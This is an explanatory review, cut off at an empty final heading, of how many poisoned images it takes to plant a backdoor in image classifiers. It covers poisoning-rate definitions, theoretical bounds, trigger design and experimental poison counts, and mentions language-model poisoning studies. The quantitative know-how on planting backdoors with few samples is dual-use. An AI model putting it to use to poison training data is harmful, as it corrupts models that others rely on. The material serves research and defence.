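# How much of a curated image dataset must be poisoned to plant a backdoor

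## What a backdoor is and how the poisoned share is counted

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule it has learned from tampered training images. The classifier behaves as its owner expects on ordinary pictures, but gives an answer the attacker chose in advance when a picture carries a particular mark, called the trigger. Tampering with training data is called poisoning. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *backdoor poisoning attack* as poisoning that makes a model behave as the adversary chose when an input follows a certain pattern.

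Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in deep neural networks, the layered models behind most image recognition, in 2017, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021). *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes one of these attacks, in which a poisoned face-recognition system identified different people wearing a certain pair of reading glasses as a person the attacker had chosen.

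*EuroSAT* (Helber, Bischke and colleagues, 2017) presents a dataset of 27,000 small image tiles from the satellite Sentinel-2A, sorted into ten land-cover classes such as forest, river, highway and industrial buildings. The paper's best model classified 98.57% of the held-out test tiles correctly. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify industrial sites as forest, and adds a small bright square to the corner of some training tiles labelled "forest". A model trained on the dataset still classifies rivers, highways and ordinary factories correctly, but it classifies a factory with the bright square in the corner as forest. The square is the trigger, and forest is the target class. The attacker may have added the square to pictures of other things and labelled them "forest" (a mislabelled attack), or added it to real forest tiles and left their labels unchanged (a clean-label attack).

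Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images, taken from every class except the target class, that the model assigns to the target class. If the target class is forest, a forest tile with the trigger on it should still be classified as forest. Counting those tiles would give a perfect model with no backdoor a score of 10% on a test set of ten equal classes. Guo and colleagues exclude the target class in their definition, as does *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025). *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate defences, defines the rate more loosely as backdoor activations divided by triggered inputs.

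Even with the exclusion, the baseline is not zero, because an untampered model mistakes some factories for forest and some triggers push images towards the target class by themselves. Seddik and Seddik (2026) point out in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* that such a trigger can reach a high success rate with no poisoning, and they do not call that a backdoor.

The owner of a model looks at its clean accuracy, so an attacker wants to leave that unchanged. Attacks usually have little effect on it. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested attacks on small images of handwritten digits and clothing. Attack success reached at least 96.7% in every condition, while clean accuracy on the digits changed by no more than 1.15 percentage points.

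### Counting poisoned images

The simplest measure is the poison count, the absolute number of poisoned images in the training set. Call it *P*, and let *N* be the number of all training images, poisoned ones included. Then

poisoning rate = *P* / *N*

For the target class alone, let *P*ₜ be the number of poisoned images that carry its label and *N*ₜ the number of all training images that carry it. Then

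class poisoning rate = *P*ₜ / *N*ₜ

Here, an image counts as part of the class on its label, whatever it shows. If all the poisoned images carry the target label, *P*ₜ equals *P*, and the poisoning rate is the class poisoning rate multiplied by the target class's share of the dataset.

For example, a dataset might contain 20,000 tiles, with 2,000 in each of ten classes. The tiles are cut from 50 large images, 400 from each. A large image is called a slide in microscopy, where it is a scan of a thin section of stained tissue, and a scene in satellite work, where it is a wide picture of the ground. An attacker poisons 100 tiles, all labelled with the target class.

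| Unit | Affected | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles in the whole set | 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Tiles in the target class | 100 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Slides or scenes, if all the tiles come from one | 1 | 50 | 2% |

All three percentages describe the same attack. The last depends on how the attacker spreads the tiles. Poisoning two from each slide would affect every source in the collection without changing the other two percentages. Clean-label attacks like the one in the forest example use only real images of the target class, so in this collection their poisoning rate cannot exceed 10%, at which point the whole class is poisoned.

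Real classes are seldom equal in size, so the poisoned share of one class can differ greatly from the poisoned share of the whole dataset. BigEarthNet, a European satellite archive, holds 590,326 tiles, most of which carry several labels. *Current Trends in Deep Learning for Earth Observation* (2022) reports that in the archive's first version the most common label, "mixed forest", appears on 217,119 tiles and the least common, "burnt areas", on 328. A hundred poisoned tiles would be 0.017% of the archive, but they would be 0.05% of the mixed forest tiles if all of them carried that label, or 30% of the burnt areas tiles if all of them carried that one.

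Published percentages also need care because papers define the poisoning rate differently. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines "poison-rate" as the share of one class that is poisoned. On a set of flower photographs in five classes, its 10% comes to between 67 and 98 images, or 1.7% to 2.5% of the whole set. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) defines "poisoning rate" as a share of the whole training set. A reader who compared the two rates directly could be off by a factor of four to six on the flower dataset, and by a factor of ten on a dataset with ten classes.

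Even a carefully defined percentage does not carry over between datasets of different sizes. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) held the poisoning rate at 1% while they changed the size of the training set. They found that success rates changed with no consistent trend across attacks, and concluded that the percentage is no use for comparing attacks. There is clearer evidence from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor with 250 documents in models of very different sizes. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the attack worked equally well on both. Images may not behave the same way, but the result is reason enough to record the count as well as the rate.

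### Slides, scenes and contributors

Tiles enter a collection a whole slide at a time, so someone who tampers with one slide before it is cut up can alter all 400 of its tiles. In the worked example, that is 2% of the collection and, if the tiles all have the same label, 20% of a class. Tiles are also removed a slide at a time, since a curator who distrusts a slide will discard all of it. If the curator sets aside a fifth of the slides at random for testing, a single poisoned slide has a one in five chance of never entering training, whereas about 80 of 100 poisoned tiles spread evenly over all the slides would remain in training.

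Existing archives are more concentrated than the worked example. NCT-CRC-HE-100K, a widely used set of bowel-cancer images in nine tissue classes, contains 100,000 tiles from only 86 slides, according to *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*. The slides came from two archives, in Mannheim and Heidelberg, as *DSR-VGG* records. A hundred poisoned tiles there would be 0.1% of the tiles. They could all sit on one slide, which is 1.2% of the slides, and that slide would have passed through one of just two institutions. BigEarthNet comes from 125 scenes, each covering 110 by 110 kilometres, as *BigEarthNet Dataset with A New Class-Nomenclature for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (2020) explains; the average scene supplies about 4,700 tiles. (Confusingly, the BigEarthNet papers call the scene a "tile" and the small piece a "patch".)

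Counting contributors can be even better. Chen and colleagues planted one kind of backdoor with 5 poisoned images, and another with about 50, in a training set of about 600,000 images. They said that so few images could be added by a single compromised member of a data-collection team.

The tile count still matters because the model trains on tiles, and the share of poisoned sources alone is not enough to predict whether the backdoor will work. Variety among the poisoned images may also matter. Truong and colleagues compared poisoned images drawn from one original class with the same number drawn from all the other classes, and in one of their models the mixed batch raised attack success from 58% to 97%. They varied classes, not slides, so it is only a guess that 100 tiles from a single slide, which are easier to slip in, would also work less well than 100 from fifty slides.

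### What curation assumes

The word "curated" covers a good deal. Four assumptions separate a curated collection from a web-scraped dataset, which software gathers automatically from public pages:

- The curators know where each image came from.
- Someone has checked the labels.
- Someone has looked at the images.
- Everyone who trains on the collection gets the same fixed copy.

The middle two are often impractical at web scale. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention scraped datasets of 9 million and 233 million items, and note that proper vetting at that size is often infeasible. The last fails when a dataset refers to web addresses whose content can change. CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework* describes attackers who take over expired domains and change the content that dataset entries point to.

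Curated archives do not all meet the four assumptions either. EuroSAT comes close, since its images have a single known satellite source and Helber and colleagues checked all 27,000 by hand several times. But they were looking for wrong labels, snow and ice, and they deliberately kept tiles with an odd colour cast so that models would learn to cope with them. This suggests that they might not have discarded an image because of a faint overlay. BigEarthNet takes its labels from an existing land-cover database, so no person labelled each tile. Its makers did inspect the tiles by eye for picture quality, and *BigEarthNet-MM* (2021) reports that they flagged 70,987 (12%) as fully covered by snow, cloud or cloud shadow. In guidance announced in *AI Data Security*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners treat data security as a concern at every stage of a system's life. According to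 Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), they regard both crowdsourced and carefully curated datasets as open to manipulation by third parties.

Curation might protect a collection by increasing the number of poisoned images an attacker needs, making them harder to insert, or making them more likely to be found. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for another. For example, a hospital archive that accepts slides only from its own scanners is harder to get poisoned images into, but if 100 poisoned tiles are enough to plant a backdoor, they are enough there too. Review can have more than one of these effects. A reviewer may catch a crude trigger, and the prospect of review may push the attacker towards fainter alterations, which can be less effective per image. When Schwarzschild and colleagues limited every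 poisoned image to a change of 8 brightness steps out of 255, all the attacks they tested grew weaker.

### What "needed" means

The smallest number of poisoned images that can plant a backdoor depends on the trigger and on the success rate the attacker demands. Chen and colleagues suggested a success rate above 90%, but an attacker content to succeed half the time may need fewer images. Seddik and Seddik describe a "budget curve", which gives the weakest trigger that reaches a demanded success rate at each poisoning rate. In their experiments, the curve also depended on how the network was trained. Networks that learned their own visual features could be backdoored with a weaker trigger, at every poisoning rate, than networks whose features stayed frozen.

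Whether a given number of poisoned images is enough depends on the rest of the set-up. Truong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the target class in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and average attack success ranged from 6% to 90% depending on the trigger and the model. Brief further training on clean images then reduced all of these averages to 9% or less. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a clean-label attack with 500 poisoned images, also on CIFAR-10. It succeeded in 86% of trials under conditions close to those of its inventors, but in 1% under a standardised test that used other networks and a tighter limit on visible changes.

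Most published figures are rates that the experimenter chose and that worked, not the minimum needed. The study of digits and clothing mentioned above tried three poisoning rates, two of them 10% and 20%. All three worked nearly perfectly, so the minimum is below the lowest of them, but the experiment doesn't show how far below. Truong and colleagues tested a range of rates. A faint striped trigger was already highly effective when 2% of the target class was poisoned, while a square in a random position did only moderately well even at rates they considered impractical.

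*SilentCall* (2026), a study of language models and hidden commands to outside software, shows how to search properly for a minimum. It varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs, set the success threshold at 90% in advance, and used four different random starting points for the runs near the minimum. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Between those numbers, success depended on the random starting point, so even a well-measured minimum is a range in which the attack sometimes works.

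## What theory says about the smallest number of poisoned samples

An experiment can show that 100 poisoned images were enough in one set-up, while a theorem can cover every dataset that meets its assumptions, and can even show that no backdoor is possible. But those assumptions are strict. Most of the theorems here apply to problems with two classes, and many only to linear models. A linear model treats an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the total decides the class. An image can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a trigger as a step in some direction through that space. Theorists call a training item a sample, since it need not be an image.

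### Room for a second rule

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) study when a mislabelled attack can work. They assume two classes, each making up at least 2% of the data, and a type of classifier that can label every clean sample correctly. The attacker poisons random samples from outside the target class, using a trigger that leaves their true class unchanged. The learner then picks the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the combined training set.

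Whether an attacker can plant a backdoor depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorisation capacity. Classifiers of the chosen type that label the clean data correctly may still disagree about inputs that never occur there. The memorisation capacity is the largest number of separate groups of such inputs that these classifiers can label in every possible combination. The attacker can plant a backdoor if the triggered images form one of these groups, but no attack can meet Manoj and Blum's conditions if the capacity for triggered images is zero. A capacity of *k* allows *k* backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

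For example, suppose the corner pixels are black (value zero) in every clean image. Their weights in a linear model then have no effect on any clean score, so an attacker can use them freely. In general, if the clean data occupy only *s* of the *d* dimensions, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least *d* − *s*. If clean data instead fill a solid region on both sides of the class boundary, any shift of a linear boundary misclassifies some clean samples, so the capacity is zero. A backdoor may still be possible, because a real attacker can tolerate a few clean errors, and a classifier more flexible than the task requires can have spare capacity even when clean data fill the whole space.

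Where there is room for a backdoor, this number of poisoned samples is enough:

*m* = *K* × (*V* + ln(1/δ)) / ε

- *m* is the poison count.
- ε is the share of triggered images on which the backdoor may fail, so 0.1 means an attack success rate of 90%.
- δ is the probability that the attacker draws an unlucky set of samples and the guarantee fails.
- *V* is the VC dimension, a measure of a classifier's flexibility: the largest number of points that classifiers of this type can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers it is *d* + 1.
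- *K* is a constant that the theorem leaves open.

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, so *V* is 785. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the formula gives about 7,900 poisoned samples times *K*. A colour tile of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so the formula gives about 123,000 times *K*. If *K* were 1, that would be about six times the size of the 20,000-tile collection in the earlier example. The formula gives a sufficient number, and the true minimum may be far smaller.

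The formula does not include the size of the clean dataset, so a count that is enough for ten thousand clean samples is also enough for ten million, even though its share is a thousand times smaller. This agrees with the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues measured in language models. Manoj and Blum also showed that an attacker who doesn't know the clean data can use a trigger in a random direction, provided the data occupy few enough of the available dimensions.

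### A fixed share, and directions with little variation

Clean images usually vary at least a little in the trigger's direction. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) analyze this case in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. Their attacker adds the same trigger to a random share ρ of the training samples (the poisoning rate), regardless of class, and gives them all the target label. They assume that clean samples become steadily rarer with distance from their class average, as in a bell curve. The trigger must also be long compared with the gap between the two class averages, unless it points away from that gap or at right angles to it.

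With the simplest way of scoring errors, their upper bounds are:

clean error ≤ (*E* + *cT*) / (1 − ρ)

triggered error ≤ (*E* + *cT*) / ρ

"Error" here means the average gap between the probability the model gives and the correct one. On triggered samples, the correct answer is the one the attacker wants. *E* is the model's ordinary error in learning the poisoned dataset, and it usually shrinks as the dataset grows. *T* measures overlap. It is the share of a class's clean samples that lie more than a quarter of the trigger's length from the class average along the trigger's direction, taken from the class where that share is larger. *c* is a constant.

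The poisoning rate has opposite effects on the two bounds. The bound on triggered error is five times the quantity in brackets at a rate of 20%, and a hundred times at 1%. For one sample in 20,000 it is 20,000 times, which guarantees nothing. The bound on clean error barely changes at low rates. A longer trigger improves both bounds, because fewer clean samples lie that far out and *T* falls.

*T* also explains why the direction matters. Suppose one pixel's brightness has a standard deviation of 40 steps across clean images, and another's has a standard deviation of 2. A trigger that adds 10 steps to the first pixel moves it by a quarter of a standard deviation. If the values follow a bell curve, that pixel is already at least 10 steps brighter than average in about 40% of clean images, and most of those images probably don't have the target label. Adding 10 steps to the second pixel moves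 it by five standard deviations, a level that fewer than one clean image in three million would reach, so almost no clean images contradict the attacker's rule.

Wang and colleagues proved that for normally distributed data, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction of least variation. Even then, its length must grow with the square root of the logarithm of the training set's size, so going from 20,000 samples to 2 million requires a trigger only about 21% longer. If clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds.

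Both results assume that the poisoned share of the dataset stays fixed as the dataset grows, whereas Manoj and Blum's formula gives a fixed number of poisoned samples. Wang and colleagues left open whether an attack can succeed with a share that shrinks towards zero, and guessed that the answer depends on the data and the learning method. Their definition of success is also loose, because it only requires the errors to stay within some constant multiple of a clean model's error, and the constant may be large.

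Their experiments fit the theory. On artificial two-dimensional data with a 20% poisoning rate, the backdoor worked best when the trigger pointed in the direction of least variation. On CIFAR-10, brightening a corner patch from a pixel value of 15 to 30 raised attack success from 87% to 99%. In a comparison of four published attacks on CIFAR-10, the three newer ones, designed to be hard to notice or detect, made relatively larger changes in low-variation directions than the plain corner patch did.

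### Fewer samples, stronger marks

If a longer trigger helps, an attacker might make up for a small number of samples by marking each one more strongly. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, calculated the rate of exchange for a linear model fitted by least squares to random data with labels of −1 and +1. If a share ρ of the samples carries a mark of strength *s* and a false label of +1, the average score of a new triggered sample is

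2*s*²ρ / (1 + *s*²ρ)

when nothing in training penalises large weights. Only the product *s*²ρ matters, so a mark ten times as strong does the same work with a hundredth of the samples. The formula describes a limit in which the numbers of samples and dimensions grow together while the share stays fixed, so it does not strictly cover a single sample.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 clean images and the attacker is free to use one pixel. The model scores each clean image correctly from the other pixels, giving −1 to ordinary images and +1 to the target class. Training leaves that part of the model fixed and fits only the free pixel's weight. The attacker takes *k* ordinary images, brightens the pixel by *s* steps and labels them +1. Each of these images now scores 2 too low, so least squares raises the pixel's weight to reduce this error. The clean images limit the weight because the pixel varies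 in them too, and any weight on it adds noise to scores that were already right. If the standard deviation of that variation is *v*, the fitted weight is 2*ks* / (10,000*v*² + *ks*²).

The table gives the number of poisoned images needed for the mark to add 1.6 points to an image's score. This moves an ordinary image from −1 to +0.6, which puts it in the target class.

| Brightening of the pixel | Poisoned images if clean images vary by 1 step | Poisoned images if clean images vary by 10 steps |
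|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 400 | 40,000 |
| 100 steps | 4 | 400 |
| 200 steps | 1 | 100 |

In the middle column, one image with a very bright pixel has the same effect as 400 images with a faint one. In the right-hand column, a single image would need its pixel brightened by 2,000 steps, but an ordinary image file allows only 255.

The single image also produces a weaker backdoor. With 400 faintly marked images, the pixel's weight is 0.16 per step, so a 7-step trigger is enough to change the answer. With one strongly marked image, the weight is 0.008 per step, so the trigger must exceed 125 steps every time the attacker uses it.

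### One poisoned sample

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025, since revised) turned this exchange into a general guarantee. Earlier proofs for a single poisoned sample assumed an attacker who knows the entire training set or its exact distribution. The attacker in this paper needs to know only the training method and its settings, the number of clean samples *n*, the maximum distance *R* of a clean sample from the origin, and a limit *B* on the size of the model's scores.

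For a linear classifier, the argument goes as follows:

1. The attacker picks a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to every clean sample. Let τ be a limit, which holds with high probability, on how far any clean sample leans towards it: 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.
2. The poisoned sample is a point at distance *r* in that direction, with the target label.
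3. During training, each clean sample can push the weights against the attacker's rule with a force of at most τ*Rr*, so all of them together push with at most *n*τ*Rr*. The poisoned sample pushes the other way with a force of *r*².
4. If *r* is large enough, the poisoned sample wins, and training cannot settle until the model gives that sample the target label with a score of at least 1.
5. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds *B* copies of the poisoned sample to an image. The image's own score is no lower than −*B*, and the addition contributes at least +*B*, so the model answers with the target class.

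The exact requirement is

*r* > ½ (*n*τ*R* + √(*n*²τ²*R*² + 4/*C*))

where *C* sets how heavily training weighs errors against large weights. For a big dataset this is close to *n*τ*R*, so the sample must grow roughly in proportion to the training set. For 20,000 colour tiles of 64 by 64 pixels, and a 95% chance that the random direction is suitable, τ works out at about 0.042. The poisoned sample would have to be about 850 times as long as the longest clean image. For 2 million tiles the figure is about 100,000 times.

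The requirement is much lower if the attacker knows a direction that is unused in clean data, such as a pixel that is always black. Then *r* only has to exceed 1/√*C*, regardless of the dataset's size, and the poisoned model gives exactly the same answers on clean data as an unpoisoned one. Manoj and Blum's attacker also uses such a direction, but their formula gives a requirement of thousands of poisoned samples instead of one.

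Peinemann and colleagues extended the guarantee to ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network, under stricter conditions. The layers must be very wide, and training must leave the weights close to their random starting values. The network must also have no bias terms, the constants that most networks add at each layer. Without them, multiplying an input by ten multiplies the output by ten, and the proof relies on this scaling to make a large trigger outweigh the rest of the image. The attacker also needs to know how sharply the network's output changes near the poisoned sample.

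In their experiments, one poisoned sample was enough, even at sizes far smaller than the theorem requires. They trained linear classifiers and ReLU networks on several datasets, including all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, sorted into vehicles and animals. The trigger worked on every test input, and accuracy on clean data fell modestly, if at all.

### What an image file can hold

These results carry over to real archives only if the poisoned sample can be stored as an image. Pixel values in an ordinary file run from 0 to 255, so the longest possible image is all white, and it is only about twice as long as a uniform mid-grey one. In a collection of bright images, such as stained tissue on a white background, the attacker has almost no room to make a sample longer than the rest. Archives of dark images or 16-bit satellite data leave more room. If pixel values usually sit near 2,000 and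 the file can store values up to 65,535, a sample could be about 33 times as long as a typical one, which is still far below 850 times.

Normalisation, the rescaling of images before training, does not help the attacker much. Subtracting the same average from every image and dividing by the same measure of spread treats the poisoned image like all the others. A pipeline that clips extreme values, or that stretches each image to the same brightness range, would shrink an oversized sample. These limits follow from how image files and pipelines work, but Peinemann and colleagues did not test them.

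In Peinemann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result, the poisoned sample was no longer than the longest clean image, but the trigger needed to activate the backdoor was about four times that length. An ordinary image file is unlikely to have room for such a change. The poisoned sample is also a random pattern that would look like static to anyone who viewed it, and they explicitly left aside whether screening would catch it. The theorem proves that a single poisoned image can backdoor certain models, but it does not show that one would be enough in a reviewed archive.

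### Does standardised imaging make backdoors easier?

Curated archives often standardise their images. A laboratory uses the same stains and scanner for every slide, and a satellite archive may draw on one sensor. If Wang and colleagues are right, the reduced variation should make a backdoor easier to plant. In the pixel example, reducing the clean variation from 10 steps to 1 cut the number of poisoned images from 100 to 1. Planting a backdoor might therefore take fewer poisoned images in a curated collection than in a varied web-scraped one of the same size.

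This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), not on microscopy or satellite archives. MNIST comes closest to standardised imaging, since its digits sit on a uniform black background. A corner patch with a pixel value of 3 reached 91% attack success on MNIST, while one with a value of 15 reached 87% on CIFAR-10. This matches the prediction, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, and clean accuracy on MNIST was also lower with the faint patch (89%, against 99% with a patch of value 30).

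There are several reasons to expect a smaller effect in practice. Web images also vary little in some directions. Neighbouring pixels are similar in almost any photograph, so a fine chequerboard pattern is unusual in web images too, and an attacker may not need standardised images to find such a direction. Training pipelines often restore variation by randomly altering colours and contrast. Some curators deliberately keep it, as Helber and colleagues did when they left tiles with odd colour casts in EuroSAT. Finally, the low variation in clean images that makes a change easy for the model to pick up may also make it easier to detect with a statistical check.

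Linear theory also omits much of what happens in a deep network, and Granziol and Flynn state that their theory does not extend to deep networks. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 0.1% of the data poisoned. The attack succeeded 2% of the time at one learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights) and 77% of the time at a rate three times as high. With 1% poisoned, it succeeded at least 90% of the time at both rates. In this experiment, the learning rate, an ordinary training setting, mattered more than anything in the formulas above, at least when the number of poisoned samples was near the minimum.

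### Complicated triggers need more samples

All the results so far give numbers of poisoned samples that are sufficient to plant a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues for a lower limit. A backdoored model has to learn a rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. If the attacker can teach it that rule with *m* labelled examples, then *m* examples are enough to learn the rule. An attacker therefore cannot succeed with fewer examples than the rule takes to learn, and cannot plant a rule that no efficient method can learn.

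By the same reasoning, a defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and knows the training procedure, can repeat the training and recover the rule. But those examples are hard to get, because a defender does not normally know which inputs carry the trigger.

The proof covers mislabelled attacks where the model can learn the rule only from the labels and the poisoned training inputs resemble the triggered inputs used later. It does not cover Peinemann and colleagues' oversized sample, because that sample looks nothing like an image with the trigger added.

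Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using text only. In one experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. The attacker needed more examples as the number of strings grew, and the number the defender needed rose at nearly the same rate. In another experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger rule depended on a single secret position in the list, the attacker's accuracy at separating triggered from ordinary inputs rose from about 50% (chance) with 10 triggered examples to 86–94% with 10,000. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers using secret weights, accuracy stayed at chance however many examples were used. The models still fitted most of their training examples in that case, but they did not learn a rule that worked on new ones.

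If this holds for images, a fixed patch in one corner should be among the triggers that need the fewest poisoned samples, and a trigger that changes from image to image should need more. The proof does not depend on the type of data, but Kaneko's measurements do not show how large the difference would be for images.

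## Experiments in which the attacker also sets the labels

In a mislabelled attack, the trigger is the only feature that explains why the poisoned images have the labels they do. Take the earlier satellite example, with the bright square on tiles of rivers, roads and factories that are all labelled "forest". Training then goes roughly like this:

1. The network classifies a marked river tile as "river", because clean tiles that look like it have that label. The marked tile's label is "forest", so the error is large and training makes a large correction to the weights.
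2. Part of this correction links water to "forest". Clean river tiles soon undo it, because they show water too and their label is "river".
3. Another part links the square to "forest". No clean tile contains the square, so nothing undoes this.
4. The marked road and factory tiles strengthen the same link. With enough of them, the square outweighs everything else in the picture.

If there are only a few marked tiles, the network may memorise them one by one, so that it fits its training labels but the square has no effect on new images. In a clean-label attack, the marked tiles do show forest, so the network can classify them correctly without using the square. This helps explain why two clean-label attacks in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) succeeded only 48% and 2% of the time with a tenth of the target class poisoned.

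*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a standardised comparison of attacks and defences, measured these corrections during training on CIFAR-10. Poisoned images caused larger corrections than clean images, and their corrections pointed in more similar directions, especially early in training. In most runs, the network also fitted the poisoned images faster. At a poisoning rate of 0.1% (50 images), each poisoned image still caused a large correction, but there were too few of them to dominate training.

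### The first experiments

In *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues planted backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied random MNIST images, added a bright pixel or a small bright pattern to the bottom right corner, and changed the labels. That corner is dark in every clean image, so it is the kind of unused direction that in theory favours the attacker. The lowest of the three poisoning rates they compared, 10% or about 6,000 images, gave a success rate of about 99%.

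BadNets trained a traffic-sign detector on a dataset of 8,612 images, after adding copies of its stop-sign images with a sticker on the sign and the label "speed limit". Depending on the sticker, the detector mistook 90% to 94% of stop signs with stickers for speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake with a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it.

The attacker in these experiments also runs the training, and Gu and colleagues sometimes had to change the training settings for the digit attacks. Their 10% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many images an attacker would need if they could only contribute data.

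Chen and colleagues studied an attacker who sets the labels but has seen neither the model nor the rest of the training data. They planted one backdoor with only 5 poisoned images, which were near-copies of a single photograph labeled with another person's name. It worked in all ten trials, but only for pictures very close to that photograph. A backdoor triggered by a pair of sunglasses on any face took 57 poisoned images to reach a success rate of about 90%.

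Less conspicuous triggers required more poisoned images. When Chen and colleagues blended black-framed reading glasses faintly into the faces, the attack succeeded 7% of the time with 57 images and large glasses, and 22% of the time with 115 images and medium glasses. With 577 images, it succeeded more than 90% of the time for all the glasses they tested.

The dataset's 600,000 photographs show 1,283 people, an average of about 470 each. For a target with that many photographs, 57 poisoned images would be 0.01% of the dataset but 11% of the images labeled with that person's name, and 577 would outnumber the real ones.

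Many later experiments used far higher rates. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, which follows the BadNets method with a small white square, never poisons less than 5% of the images, or about 3,000.

### Lowering the count until the attack fails

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, kept every poisoning rate below 1%. One of their datasets was CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. They tried several triggers on it, including a visible patch like the one in BadNets and a pattern blended over the whole image. The attacker took an average of one to five images from each of the 99 non-target classes, added the trigger and relabeled them as the target class, which has 500 real images.

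The table gives average attack success over three trials for images chosen at random and for images chosen by a method that Zhu and colleagues designed.

| Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Class poisoning rate | Patch, random images | Patch, selected images | Blended pattern, random images | Blended pattern, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.198% | 17% | 8% | 18% | 38% | 39% |
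| 198 | 0.396% | 28% | 37% | 52% | 60% | 67% |
| 297 | 0.594% | 37% | 51% | 58% | 69% | 82% |
| 396 | 0.792% | 44% | 60% | 63% | 77% | 90% |
| 495 | 0.99% | 50% | 65% | 70% | 81% | 93% |

The attack becomes effective gradually as more images are patched. With 99 patched images it mostly fails, and with 495 its success rate is still well below 90%. Those 495 images make up just under 1% of the dataset, but half of the images labelled as the target class.

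The selection method trains a stand-in model and picks images that this model classifies confidently when clean but that the trigger does not yet push into the target class. A trigger that the network can learn from these hard cases should also work on easier images. Selection moderately reduced the number of images needed. With the blended pattern, 297 selected images did as well as 495 random ones, and with the patch, 396 selected images nearly matched 495 random ones. Selection made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 at the smallest count tested, 27 images, where the attacks barely worked.

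Selecting which images to poison can also make an attack less effective. Wu and colleagues chose the images that a clean model was least sure about, and at a 1% poisoning rate this generally did worse than choosing at random. At 10%, the choice hardly mattered. Zhu and colleagues' method requires access to the whole dataset, which is realistic for a public archive, but an attacker who can only submit a few slides or scenes has far fewer images to choose from.

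### The number of classes and the kind of trigger

Zhu and colleagues ran similar sweeps on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training photographs in 200 classes. The next table compares the three datasets at about 200 poisoned images, chosen at random. It adds a third trigger, a faint pattern that a neural network generates separately for each image.

| Dataset | Classes | Poisoned images | Class poisoning rate | Patch | Blended pattern | Image-specific pattern |
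|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 216 | 4% | 82% | 76% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 198 | 28% | 37% | 60% | 7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 199 | 28% | 5% | 67% | 34% |

The patch becomes less effective as the number of classes grows. The two CIFAR datasets are the same size, so the poisoning rate doesn't explain the difference between them. The class poisoning rate doesn't either, because it is seven times higher on CIFAR-100, where the patch does worse. Possibly, because CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, against 5,000 in CIFAR-10, a network may have to memorise more of its ordinary training images and may memorise the poisoned ones too. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it doesn't explain why the blended pattern did better on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-100.

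By Kaneko's argument, a trigger that changes from image to image should need more poisoned samples than a fixed patch. On CIFAR-10 it needed about four times as many, with 432 images giving 60% success, compared with 63% for 108 images with the patch. But on Tiny-ImageNet the image-specific pattern was more effective at every poison count, so a network won't necessarily learn a fixed patch, even though it may be the simpler rule.

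The number of poisoned images needed also depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker can try to shift each triggered image to the next class in the list, rather than send them all to one class. The network then has to combine the trigger with what the picture shows. With a patch on 108 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, this succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 63% for a single target class. With 432 images, the figures were 76% and 89%.

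### Size, position and colour of a patch

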